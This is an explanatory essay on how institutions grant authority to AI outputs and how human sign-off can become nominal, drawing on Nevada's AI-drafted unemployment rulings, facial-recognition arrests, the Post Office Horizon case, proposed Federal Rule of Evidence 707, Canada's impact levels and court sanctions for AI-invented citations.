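# Staged authority for AI outputs, and how human review becomes a formality

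## What it means for an institution to accept an AI output

Under staged authority, an institution gives an AI output weight only after the output, or the system that produced it, has passed set checks. An AI output is anything an AI system produces that an institution might use, such as a text, a score, a proof, a diagnosis or a recommendation. Courts, journals, hospitals, government agencies and companies all have to decide what they can use such outputs for. In many of them, the last check is a person who must sign before anyone acts on the output. Showing that this person would notice a bad output takes evidence beyond the signature.

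### An unemployment ruling in Nevada

Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation decides who receives unemployment benefits. When someone appeals a decision, a state employee called an appeals referee holds a hearing, takes evidence and testimony, and issues a written ruling within 30 days. In September 2023 the department began working with Google on software to help write those rulings. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the software compares the hearing transcript with earlier cases and with state and federal law, then gives the referee a recommended decision.

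The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* described the tool in early 2026, when the department was about to put it into use. The tool could produce a ruling in five minutes, compared with between ten minutes and several hours without it. The referee must sign every ruling, and the review before signing adds 10 to 30 minutes. Google's contract required 90 percent accuracy, measured by the share of decisions that state workers judged correct. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to draw on all the documents in a case. The department's director said that staff had fixed both faults.

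Nevada DETR wrote in an award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), that referees keep "full authority and accountability" for every final decision. In the same entry, it credited the tool with cutting decision times by up to 75 percent, a figure that predates the tool's use on live appeals. A critic quoted in the headline of Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* objected that the tool saves time only if the review is "very cursory". This is true for simple appeals, since five minutes of drafting and ten of review take longer than the ten minutes a referee needs alone. The objection goes too far for complicated appeals, because a referee who ran the hearing already knows the case, and checking a ruling can be quicker than writing it. Still, the tool saves the most time when half an hour of review replaces several hours of work.

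### Standing

An output's standing is the status an institution's rules give it, from inadmissible to binding. DETR's draft is a recommendation. Once the referee signs it, the same text becomes a ruling, and the state pays or refuses to pay based on it.

The philosopher John Searle gave a general account of how such a change is possible. *What Is an Institution?* (Searle, 2007) defines an institution as any collectively accepted system of rules that lets people create institutional facts. The rules typically take the form "X counts as Y in context C". Institutional facts, unlike brute facts, depend on people's acceptance. Smith and Searle's *The Construction of Social Reality* (2003) gives the existence of Utah as an example of an institutional fact and the planet Earth as an example of a brute one. *Status functions and institutional facts* (Searle, 2015) compares a knife, which cuts because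 of its physical structure, with a twenty-dollar bill, which buys things only because people accept it as money. Searle calls a function like the bill's a status function. Status functions bring what he calls deontic powers, which are rights, duties, permissions and authorizations.

In Nevada's unemployment insurance system, a text with a referee's signature on it counts as a ruling on an appeal. The ruling can give a claimant a right to money and the department a duty to pay it. The signature gives an output this standing whether or not the output is correct. Even a draft that gets the law and the facts exactly right pays nobody until a referee signs it, and a signed ruling that rests on the wrong statute binds the claimant until someone overturns it. Overturning it may be hard. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024), a Fordham IPLJ article on the Nevada plan, quotes the rule that a district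 court "cannot substitute its own judgment" for the referee's.

Searle was replying to Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala, who hold that "counts as" rules reduce to instructions about behaviour. On their analysis, property in land is a pair of strategies: use the land if you occupied it first, and keep off if the other person did. Searle answers that no set of instructions adds up to a right, and that his opponents reintroduce the word "right" when they summarize their own example. This disagreement affects how to classify an AI output. DETR's draft is a recommendation under the written rule, but judged by patterns of behaviour, it works as a ruling if every referee signs it unchanged.

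### Verification, review and approval

Reliance means acting on an output or passing it on as true. Before anyone relies on an output, an institution can verify it by having a person or program check it against a source independent of the AI that produced it. A referee verifies a draft when she opens the Nevada statutes to see whether the cited section exists and covers the case, and a simple program that looks up every citation also verifies the draft. Human review is a person's examination of the output, before or after it takes effect. Even an attentive review can verify nothing. If the referee has only the draft and the same system's summary of the hearing, she can follow the reasoning line by line and never see the document that the software missed.

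Approval is the recorded act of accepting an output, and the record looks the same whether the reviewer spent half an hour with the transcript or half a minute with the last paragraph. TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI to help decide if people should receive* describes a procedure planned in 2024 in which a reviewer who agrees with the AI's draft signs it. If the reviewer disagrees, staff revise the document and the agency looks into what went wrong. Disagreeing therefore creates more work and more records than agreeing, which only requires a signature. A year without investigations would be equally consistent with excellent drafts and with nobody reading them. Review is nominal when it produces approvals but would not catch errors.

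Two rates help to tell these situations apart. The override rate is the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject or change, and the catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that they detect. Suppose the software drafts 100 rulings and ten are wrong, which is the error rate the Nevada contract allows. A referee who changes ten sound drafts and signs all the wrong ones has an override rate of 10 percent and a catch rate of zero. An institution can compute override rates from its ordinary records, but it can't compute a catch rate without knowing which outputs were wrong. Some institutions therefore place known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the review queue to see who finds them.

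Nevada has no such figures. Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026) reported in September that the tool was already in use but no one had reviewed cases where it failed or where automation bias may have played a part. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. State senator Dina Neal wanted to know how many errors had needed a human response and not received one. Committee chair Edgar Flores said lawmakers had heard of people who tried to reach a human during their appeal and could not.

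### Formal and real authority

Long before language models, economists had a theory of why someone might approve a recommendation without evaluating it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. In the model, an agent investigates possible projects and recommends one to a principal, who has the right to decide. The principal can study the projects too, but this takes time and effort. If she learns enough, she picks the project she likes best. If she learns nothing, she "rubber-stamps" the agent's recommendation, which is rational because some of the projects are bad and she cannot tell which.

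Let E be the probability that the principal informs herself and e the probability that the agent does. Her preferred project is worth B to her. The agent's preferred project is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of informing herself. With probability (1 − E)e she is uninformed and the agent is informed, and in those cases the agent has real authority. The gain from a little more information, before its cost, is (1 − eα)B. It shrinks as the agent becomes better informed and better aligned with her.

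In Aghion and Tirole's model, the referee can be treated as the principal and the drafting software as the agent. The fit is imperfect because their agent has his own interests and errs on purpose, whereas the software may simply be wrong. But their argument about information still applies if α measures how good an average draft is by the referee's standards. If the software always produces an answer (e = 1) and the referee informs herself about one appeal in five, she signs every ruling but decides only a fifth of them herself. Further study is worth 0.1B to her when α is 0.9, but only 0.01B when α is 0.99. Better software therefore gives her less reason to study an appeal, although each remaining error harms the claimant as much as before.

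A heavier caseload has the same effect, and so does urgency. In an extension of Aghion and Tirole's model to many subordinates, the more total attention the principal gives them, the harder the next hour is to spare. On urgency, they mention external members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they first become involved when the document arrives. A colleague who received only the draft would be no better placed than those jury members, though a Nevada referee who ran the hearing is.

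A principal can also keep formal authority without approving actions in advance. Under what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the agent acts without asking, and the principal can stop or reverse the action afterwards, at a cost. She intervenes only when the damage exceeds that cost. A benefits agency working this way would send out rulings at once and correct the serious mistakes later, while the people wrongly refused went without money.

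### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can lack more than information. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and derives four conditions that the person in charge must meet.

- **Causal power.** The person can change the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option", and so is the right to object in an office that ignores objections by default.
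- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation to see that something is going wrong and what would help. The knowledge need not be perfect.
- **Self-control.** The person can choose a course of action and carry it through. Someone who watches a fleet of driverless vehicles, in a job so uneventful that any normal mind would wander, fails here without any fault of character.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk. A hiring manager who must guard against unfairness and also invite only the strongest-looking candidates may have intentions that pull apart.

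A DETR referee formally has causal power because she can refuse to sign. Whether she has epistemic access depends on how much of the file she can open in 10 to 30 minutes.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. On this account, a reviewer who could not have known that a draft was wrong is not morally responsible for the error, even though her name is on the ruling. The account fits less well when a reviewer had the file and the time to read it but never opened it, since most people would blame her for not knowing. Sterz and colleagues say effectiveness comes in degrees and leave open how much of it a given setting needs. Legal tests of human involvement are a separate matter.

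### Deferring to a system that is usually right

If the software is right more often than the referee, why should she weigh the case at all? Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority for someone when it is substantially better placed than that person to find the truth in some domain. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems may qualify and considers how their users should respond. One answer, preemptionism, is that the system's output should replace the user's own reasons. The argument is that if a source has a reliably better track record than you, mixing your judgment into its verdict lowers your accuracy. This argument has force, because in a yes-or-no case, a referee who is right in only a third of her disagreements with the draft makes the rulings less accurate on average when she acts on them.

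Lange nevertheless prefers to treat the output as a weighty reason added to the user's own, because AI systems are opaque and do not show the hesitation or doubt that might put a listener on guard. On this view, the user should defer by default, but not when the question falls outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. DETR's tests turned up two of these situations, a tool that cited the wrong law and a tool that overlooked documents. But a referee can discover that a document is missing only by comparing the draft with the file, so Lange's default requires some of the checking that deference is supposed to save.

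Epistemic authority also differs from standing. The software's draft becomes a ruling only when the rules make it one, however good the software's record is, and Nevada's rules require a human signature.

### Why a person signs

Part of the reason is that somebody has to answer for the result. *How should AI knowledge be governed?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about education. A teacher who marks an answer wrong can explain where the student's reasoning went wrong, suggest another teacher or a textbook if the student disagrees, and take responsibility for a mistake. Training, certification, peer review and appeal all help check the teacher's judgment. Students now ask AI systems the same questions and rely on the answers, but the systems have none of these checks. Li and colleagues add that when a model keeps misleading students about one concept, educators cannot correct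 just that error.

Their argument is stronger for the model than for its outputs, which an institution can correct one at a time, as DETR planned to do. In that case, the department's staff answer for the outputs. Software can generate an explanation on request, but it cannot lose a licence or face discipline. Its supplier can answer for its general performance, as Google does under a contract with an accuracy requirement, but the required 90 percent is an average and doesn't guarantee that a particular claimant's ruling is correct.

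Institutions therefore have a person sign for the output. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, observes that it still takes a licensed physician to prescribe, a licensed attorney to appear in court and a licensed engineer to sign off on a bridge, while AI supplies more and more of the content of those acts. Competent-looking work used to be decent evidence of a competent author, but it no longer is now that AI can produce it so easily. In Lovén's view, licensing rules have no terms for what a credential asserts when the substance of the work came from somewhere else. One remedy he lists is to make license holders strictly liable for any AI-produced output they sign. That would give them a motive to check the output, but not the time or documents they need to do so.

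### The order of the work

An institution that grants authority in stages first decides how an output may be used, because a lead for an investigator needs far less checking than a binding decision. It then verifies the output against independent sources and appoints a reviewer with the power, information and time to change the result. Next, it tests whether the review catches errors. DETR had planned little for this step. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reported that a governance committee would meet weekly while staff tuned the model and quarterly once it went live, to watch for hallucinations (fabricated statements that the system presents as fact) and bias. Those meetings would check the software, but Neal had asked about the people who sign. Last, the institution widens, narrows or withdraws the AI's authority based on what it finds. DETR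 has already done this once, when it dropped a plan to use AI for invoicing after concluding that the promised benefits had not arrived.

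## Choosing what an AI output may count for

Nevada treats its software's text as a recommendation. The state could instead have banned the software, used it only to point referees to relevant statutes, or issued its rulings without a referee's signature. Institutions have given AI outputs six main levels of standing. At the lowest, they bar the output. At the second, it may count as a lead, which justifies only further investigation. The third level is a draft, which becomes a person's own statement once that person adopts it. The fourth is advice, which a decision-maker weighs before making her own decision. At the fifth, institutions presume the output correct, so it stands unless someone produces evidence against it. At the highest, the output is decisive and takes effect without anyone's approval.

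### Barred text on Wikipedia

In March 2026, volunteer editors of the English Wikipedia prohibited the use of large language models to write or rewrite articles. The vote was 40 to 2, according to Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles*. Such text often violates the site's core content policies, which call for objective writing, reliable sources and no original research, according to Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models. Editors may still ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, as long as a human reviews them and the model adds no content. They may also use one for translation under separate guidance.

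Anyone can correct a Wikipedia article in a minute, but finding a false sentence requires opening the cited source and reading it, and a model can produce false sentences much faster than volunteers can check them. The ban lets editors reject text without checking its sources, provided they can tell where the text came from. Often they can't be sure. The guideline warns that some people write like language models and that style alone does not justify sanctions, and it advises editors to consider whether the text meets the content policies. In doubtful cases, editors therefore still have to check the sources.

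### Facial recognition as a lead

A facial recognition search starts with a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. The software converts the face into a list of numbers, compares it with faces in a database of driver's licence or booking photos, and returns the most similar ones. It can return a close match even when the person in the picture is not in the database. Police departments therefore usually class a match as an investigative lead. Under the New York Police Department's policy, for example, a match alone does not establish probable cause, the standard that US police must meet to arrest someone.

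In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a still from the shop's video through facial recognition software, which returned an old licence photo of Robert Williams. The state police warned in their report that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. A Detroit detective then put the photo in a lineup of six and showed the lineup to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams. In January 2020 police arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

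The lineup added very little evidence, though the detective could have seen it as the further investigation that the warning called for. The software had picked Williams because he looked like the man in the video, so a witness comparing six photos with the same video was likely to pick him too. Even an eyewitness to the crime faces this problem. In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after the victim picked her photo from a lineup that followed a facial recognition match.

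The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people after a facial recognition match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". The newspaper counted eight known wrongful arrests nationwide and found that police had skipped basic steps, such as checking alibis. Christopher Gatlin of St. Louis, one of the eight, spent 16 months in jail. An error rate can't be calculated from these cases because many departments don't disclose how often they use the software. Most of the people wrongly arrested were Black, and federal tests published in 2019 had found that many algorithms produced more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones.

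Detroit changed its rules when it settled Williams's lawsuit for $300,000 in June 2024. Its officers may no longer arrest someone based only on a match, or on a match followed directly by a lineup. They need independent and reliable evidence linking a suspect to the crime before they can put that person in a lineup. The city also agreed to train officers on the technology's errors and to audit cases since 2017 in which police had used it to obtain an arrest warrant. Violations are now easier to recognize because the settlement specifies what officers need in addition to a match, while the old warning stated only that a match was not enough.

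### Drafts that a person adopts

arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before peer review, is stricter about unchecked AI text than about AI text as such. Its policy, which Gault (2026) quotes, permits authors to use AI as a tool if they disclose it and the research meets arXiv's standards. FlowingData (2026) reproduces a statement by Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, that everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". Authors who submit text they evidently did not check face a one-year ban.

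arXiv's threshold for a ban is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", according to its scientific director (quoted in CERN Courier, 2026). Examples include citations to papers that do not exist and a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers. This high threshold protects careful authors from false accusations, but it also lets an author avoid a ban by deleting the note and fixing the references without checking any calculations.

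bioRxiv and medRxiv, the equivalent servers for biology and medicine, ask for more than responsibility after the fact. Under openRxiv's *How we're approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026), authors who use AI must review the work, stand behind it and have "intellectual input into the interpretation". They must also be verifiable human beings with an affiliation to an organization that can look into misconduct. The servers may decline a paper whose discussion or conclusions come entirely from AI, even if nobody has found a false statement in it.

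A bad police report can do more damage than a bad preprint, because prosecutors use police reports to decide on charges and officers use them to refresh their memory before testifying. Draft One, a product of the body-camera maker Axon, turns the audio from an officer's camera into a draft report for the officer to edit and sign. In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told local police it would not accept reports written with such tools. The office had seen an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who was not at the scene.

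California regulates AI-drafted police reports under Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026. A report written wholly or partly with AI must carry a notice saying so on every page. The officer must sign a statement that they have reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct. Until the officer signs, the AI's draft does not count as the officer's statement. The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the AI and which recordings the AI drew on.

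The requirement to keep drafts matters because the signature alone doesn't show whether the officer read the text. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Draft One did not originally keep its drafts. A defence lawyer who has the first draft can compare it with the signed report and the recording. A department can also calculate its officers' override rate from the drafts, and check the recordings for errors the officers missed.

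### Advice

openRxiv uses automated tools to screen submissions, and here it treats the output as advice. Its staff make every decision, drawing on several tools and on outside scientists, and authors can appeal. A tool that flags a paper gives the staff a reason to look at it, but their decision need not reproduce anything the tool wrote. Nevada's software falls between advice and a draft, because its recommendation comes as a ruling ready to sign.

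### The presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable. Before April 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal because it considered the requirement burdensome and thought that most computer errors were either obvious or the result of bad data entry. Parliament passed the repeal in 1999.

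In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, a non-AI accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch liable for it. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that involved Horizon, most of them prosecuted by the Post Office itself.

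Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant, convicted of stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers argued that Horizon might be at fault, and the expert they hired repeatedly asked for the data he needed to test this but did not get all of it. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, and an Act of Parliament quashed most of the rest in 2024.

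People disagree about how much of this was due to the presumption. The Court of Appeal blamed the Post Office, which had failed to investigate Horizon properly or to disclose what it knew about the faults. On that view, honest disclosure would have given defendants the evidence they needed to rebut the presumption. But the presumption made disclosure decisive, because the law expected a subpostmaster to raise a doubt about the system before the Post Office had to prove that it worked. She could see only her own screen and receipts, while the Post Office and Fujitsu had the error logs.

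In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists recommended changing that order, so that anyone relying on computer evidence would first disclose the system's known faults and audit records, and prove its reliability if those were inadequate. But almost all evidence now passes through a computer, and a general duty to prove reliability could delay trials by requiring proof for breath-test readings and text messages that nobody seriously doubts. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reform, including on which kinds of software a new rule should cover. That consultation closed in April 2025 and did not itself change the presumption.

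### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

In US federal courts, a party calling an expert witness must show under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. A party might avoid this test by offering an AI's output without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a facial recognition result presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. The opposing party would learn little by cross-examining that witness and could not cross-examine the software.

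The committee responded by proposing Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. The rule would apply the four requirements of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* cites the committee's example of an AI diagnostic report offered in a malpractice case to show that a doctor had missed a diagnosis. Thermometers, scales and other simple instruments would be exempt.

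The comments were divided. An association of trial lawyers feared that the rule would apply to location data and surveillance footage that courts already routinely admit. Others worried that poorer litigants could not afford the experts they would need. The Justice Department, which had cast the only vote against publication, thought that Rule 702 already covered AI and that the new rule addressed a speculative problem. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

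Furman describes a revised draft that responds to some of these points. The draft refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence and requires reasonable notice to the other side. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof. Some commenters had suggested unbiased validation tests for this purpose.

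Rule 707 is not in force. The advisory committee declined to recommend it in May 2026, and in June its parent committee left it for further study. A symposium on whether the rule is needed was planned for October. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* urged the organizers to ask whether a party can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial when there is no expert to cross-examine. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years away at the earliest.

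Rule 707 would place the burden on the party offering the output, whereas the English presumption places it first on the party resisting the output. The rule might not have helped the subpostmasters, though, because the revised draft defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and an accounting program that adds up a branch's transactions may do none of these. It would not have prevented Williams's arrest either, because rules of evidence apply at trial and his case never reached one.

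### Outputs that decide alone

Some institutions let an output take effect with no human approval, usually within narrow limits. German administrative law allows a fully automated decision only where a statute permits it and an official would have no discretion. For some visitor visa applications, software used by Canada's immigration department can determine that an applicant meets the eligibility requirements, but it cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. An officer considers the applicants the software does not find eligible, and also checks whether there are security or other grounds to keep an applicant out. A wrong finding of eligibility may still cause harm.

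### How to choose a level

Decisions about what an AI output may count for should start with how severe a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it. Dropping the charges against Williams did not give him back his 30 hours in custody, and quashing Misra's conviction did not undo her prison sentence. An error in a Wikipedia article can mislead readers, but an editor can remove it. The authority an output deserves may also depend on its use, since a face match can justify looking up someone's alibi without justifying an arrest.

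The effort needed to check an output can matter as much as the severity of its errors. Wikipedia bars some AI-generated text because checking it takes so much work, even though most of the errors can be reversed. An output with serious consequences may deserve high standing if an easy, independent check can confirm it. When no such check exists, a person has to judge the content, and the institution needs to know how much that person can review.

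*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses the limit on review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. Suppose an office receives 200 drafts a week, each needing half an hour of review, and its reviewers have 60 hours. Reviewing every draft properly would take 100 hours, so they can do this for only 60 percent of them. They must leave the rest unread or spend less time on each draft. If they must sign off every draft, the record will still show 200 approvals.

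If the workload grows by 30 percent a year, hiring enough reviewers to double capacity postpones the shortage by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Naito therefore argues for limiting what enters the queue. The argument covers fields where errors can do severe or irreversible harm, no mechanical check can establish correctness, people or organizations are accountable for errors, and anyone can submit. A hospital department reading its own patients' scans doesn't meet the last condition. The formula is a hypothesis that Naito has not calibrated on real institutions, and the growth rate is an assumption. Still, the arithmetic shows why a review rule that works for a pilot project may fail later.

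arXiv has already run into this limit. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter generated almost 9,000 support tickets, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Since October 2026 each researcher may submit only two papers a month and have three under consideration at once. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap. It limits each author without judging the content of any paper, but the total can still rise if more people submit.

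Last, an institution should consider who can contest the output, and with what information. An author whose paper openRxiv declines knows the paper and can appeal. A subpostmaster knew that she had not taken the money but could not inspect the system that recorded it as missing. Presuming that an output is correct is dangerous, even if mistakes are rare, when the affected person lacks the records needed to show a mistake. An institution that wants to make that presumption should first give the person access to those records.

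These considerations can conflict, and some institutions use a scoring scheme to resolve them. Stanford University's *AI Security Framework* classifies systems by the severity of possible consequences, by audience, and by whether they come from an unapproved outside supplier. Low- and moderate-risk systems can go into use after their owners complete a checklist, while high-risk systems and those from unapproved suppliers need a separate data risk assessment. Audience affects the safeguards a system needs but not which route it takes, so a moderate-risk tool gets the same self-service route whether it serves one employee or the public. The framework covers the approval of systems and does not specify whether a person must approve each output.

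### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making does address that question. It has applied to federal departments since 2019 and covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Before using such a system, a department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Its questions about the system, its data, the kind of decision and the people affected produce a raw impact score, and those about consultation and safeguards produce a mitigation score. If the department earns at least 80 percent of the available mitigation points, it deducts 15 percent from the raw score. The final score, as a share of the maximum, determines the impact level.

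| Level | Share of maximum score | Likely effects of a decision | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| III | 51–75% | High; difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human must make the final decision |
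| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A human must make the final decision |

Higher levels also bring stricter requirements for outside review, explanation and approval of the system. At level IV, the department needs permission from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration.

Suppose a Canadian department wanted to use software like Nevada's to rule on benefit appeals, and the department's answers gave a raw score of 58 percent of the maximum. If it earned 70 percent of the mitigation points, it would get no deduction, so the system would be at level III and an official would have to make the final decision in every appeal. If the department then consulted more widely, documented its tests and improved its safeguards until it had 82 percent of the points, its score would fall to 0.85 × 58, or 49.3 percent. That would put the system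 at level II, where the directive would let the software issue rulings without an official's direct involvement.

The deduction has some merit because it rewards departments for work that should make errors rarer. But when the software wrongly refuses a claimant, that person loses the same income at level II as at level III, and may find the refusal just as hard to reverse. Departments also answer the assessment questions themselves, so they have a reason to look for the few extra points that would remove the need for a human decision, but they must publish the results, which lets outsiders challenge the answers. For benefit appeals, a safer rule would use the raw score to decide whether a human must make the final decision, and let good safeguards reduce only the other requirements.

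## Checking citations and factual statements before filing or publishing

An institution that accepts AI output as a draft or as advice still has to check whether the output's statements are true. Most professional documents cite sources for their statements, such as court decisions, scientific papers or testimony, so much of the work consists of comparing the document with its sources. Courts have the most developed rules for this. Long before AI, a lawyer who signed a filing was certifying that the law in it was real.

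### Four questions about every source

1. **Does the source exist?** The checker looks up the reference in a database independent of the AI, and confirms that the name, date and number belong to the same document. Software can do this in seconds.
2. **Does it say what the draft claims?** The checker opens the source, finds the quoted words on the cited page, and reads enough around them to see whose view they express. A sentence in a judgment may only summarize the losing side's argument.
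3. **Is it still good?** Courts overrule decisions, legislatures amend statutes and journals retract papers. Lawyers use a citator, an index that lists later decisions citing a case and warns if one of them has overturned it.
4. **Does the argument leave out a source that matters?** Nobody can answer this by checking the citations in the draft. Someone has to run a fresh search. US ethics rules require lawyers to disclose a binding decision that goes directly against them if the other side has missed it.

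*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the citation errors in court filings into five kinds. Their companion article, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, explains that a database lookup catches two of these: a citation that matches no case, and one whose name and number belong to different cases. Someone has to read the opinion to catch a wrong page number, an altered quotation or a misrepresented holding.

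They also tested whether AI could do that reading, using 1,300 passages in which 1,107 of 4,499 citations contained an error. GPT-5 with search tools found 84.4 percent of the errors, but only 52.8 percent of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the official pagination. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are correct, was 55 percent. This implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct, and probably fewer would be in an ordinary brief with fewer errors. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

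Some false statements have no citation to look up. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a filing that included police testimony invented by ChatGPT, which a reviewer could catch only by checking the trial record. To check a number in an AI-written study, a reviewer needs to trace it back to the data and code behind it.

### A real case with invented contents

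In January 2026 the plaintiffs in a Delaware dispute over legal fees filed a brief that relied on *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a 2002 decision of the same court. The brief cited it for the principle that fiduciaries (people, such as company directors, who must act in another's interest) almost always have financial stakes aligned with the organizations they serve. Anyone who looked up *Perconti* would have found a real case. But the judge pointed out in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026) that it concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and contains no such principle.

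Five days after the brief was filed, the defendants' lawyers reported that it contained invented citations and quotations. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had revised the text with generative AI, and filed a correction that removed the quotation marks around the false statements of law but kept the statements. He then insisted that his authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced".

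Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes how the brief came to be filed. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training. A junior attorney and a paralegal had checked the citations, and the lawyer filed the brief without opening the cases himself. In November 2026 the court fined him $2,500 and spared the firm because of its safeguards. *Perconti* would have passed the citation check if the junior attorney and paralegal confirmed only that each case existed.

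The Delaware Court of Chancery had seen this kind of error before. In *An v. Archblock* (2025), it found that a motion had attributed a sentence about delaying discovery to a real case about an arrest warrant for contempt. The judge could not find the sentence in any case from any state.

### From Mata to certification orders

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury he said he suffered on a flight. In 2023 one of his lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited six nonexistent decisions in a brief, which a colleague signed without reading any of them. Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find the decisions. Mata's lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of the six, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, and the reply was yes. The reply could not verify the case because it came from the system that had generated it.

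Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He didn't need a rule about AI, because under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, anyone who signs a filing certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, they believe it is supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing that law. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes Castel's reasoning that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

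In June 2025, the High Court in London ruled on false citations in *Ayinde v Haringey* and a second case heard with it. In *Ayinde*, a trainee barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a homeless man's claim against a London council. In the other, a claim for about £89 million against two banks, 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's legal research. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It listed its other powers, which range from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. It found that guidance alone was not enough and called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures.

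Some judges require an additional certificate. In May 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a human had checked any AI-drafted text against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI* applied to only one person, the petitioner in *An v. Archblock*. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Florida's Supreme Court imposed a broader requirement in May 2026, amending the state's court rules so that filings must include verification that the authorities in them "exist and are accurately cited".

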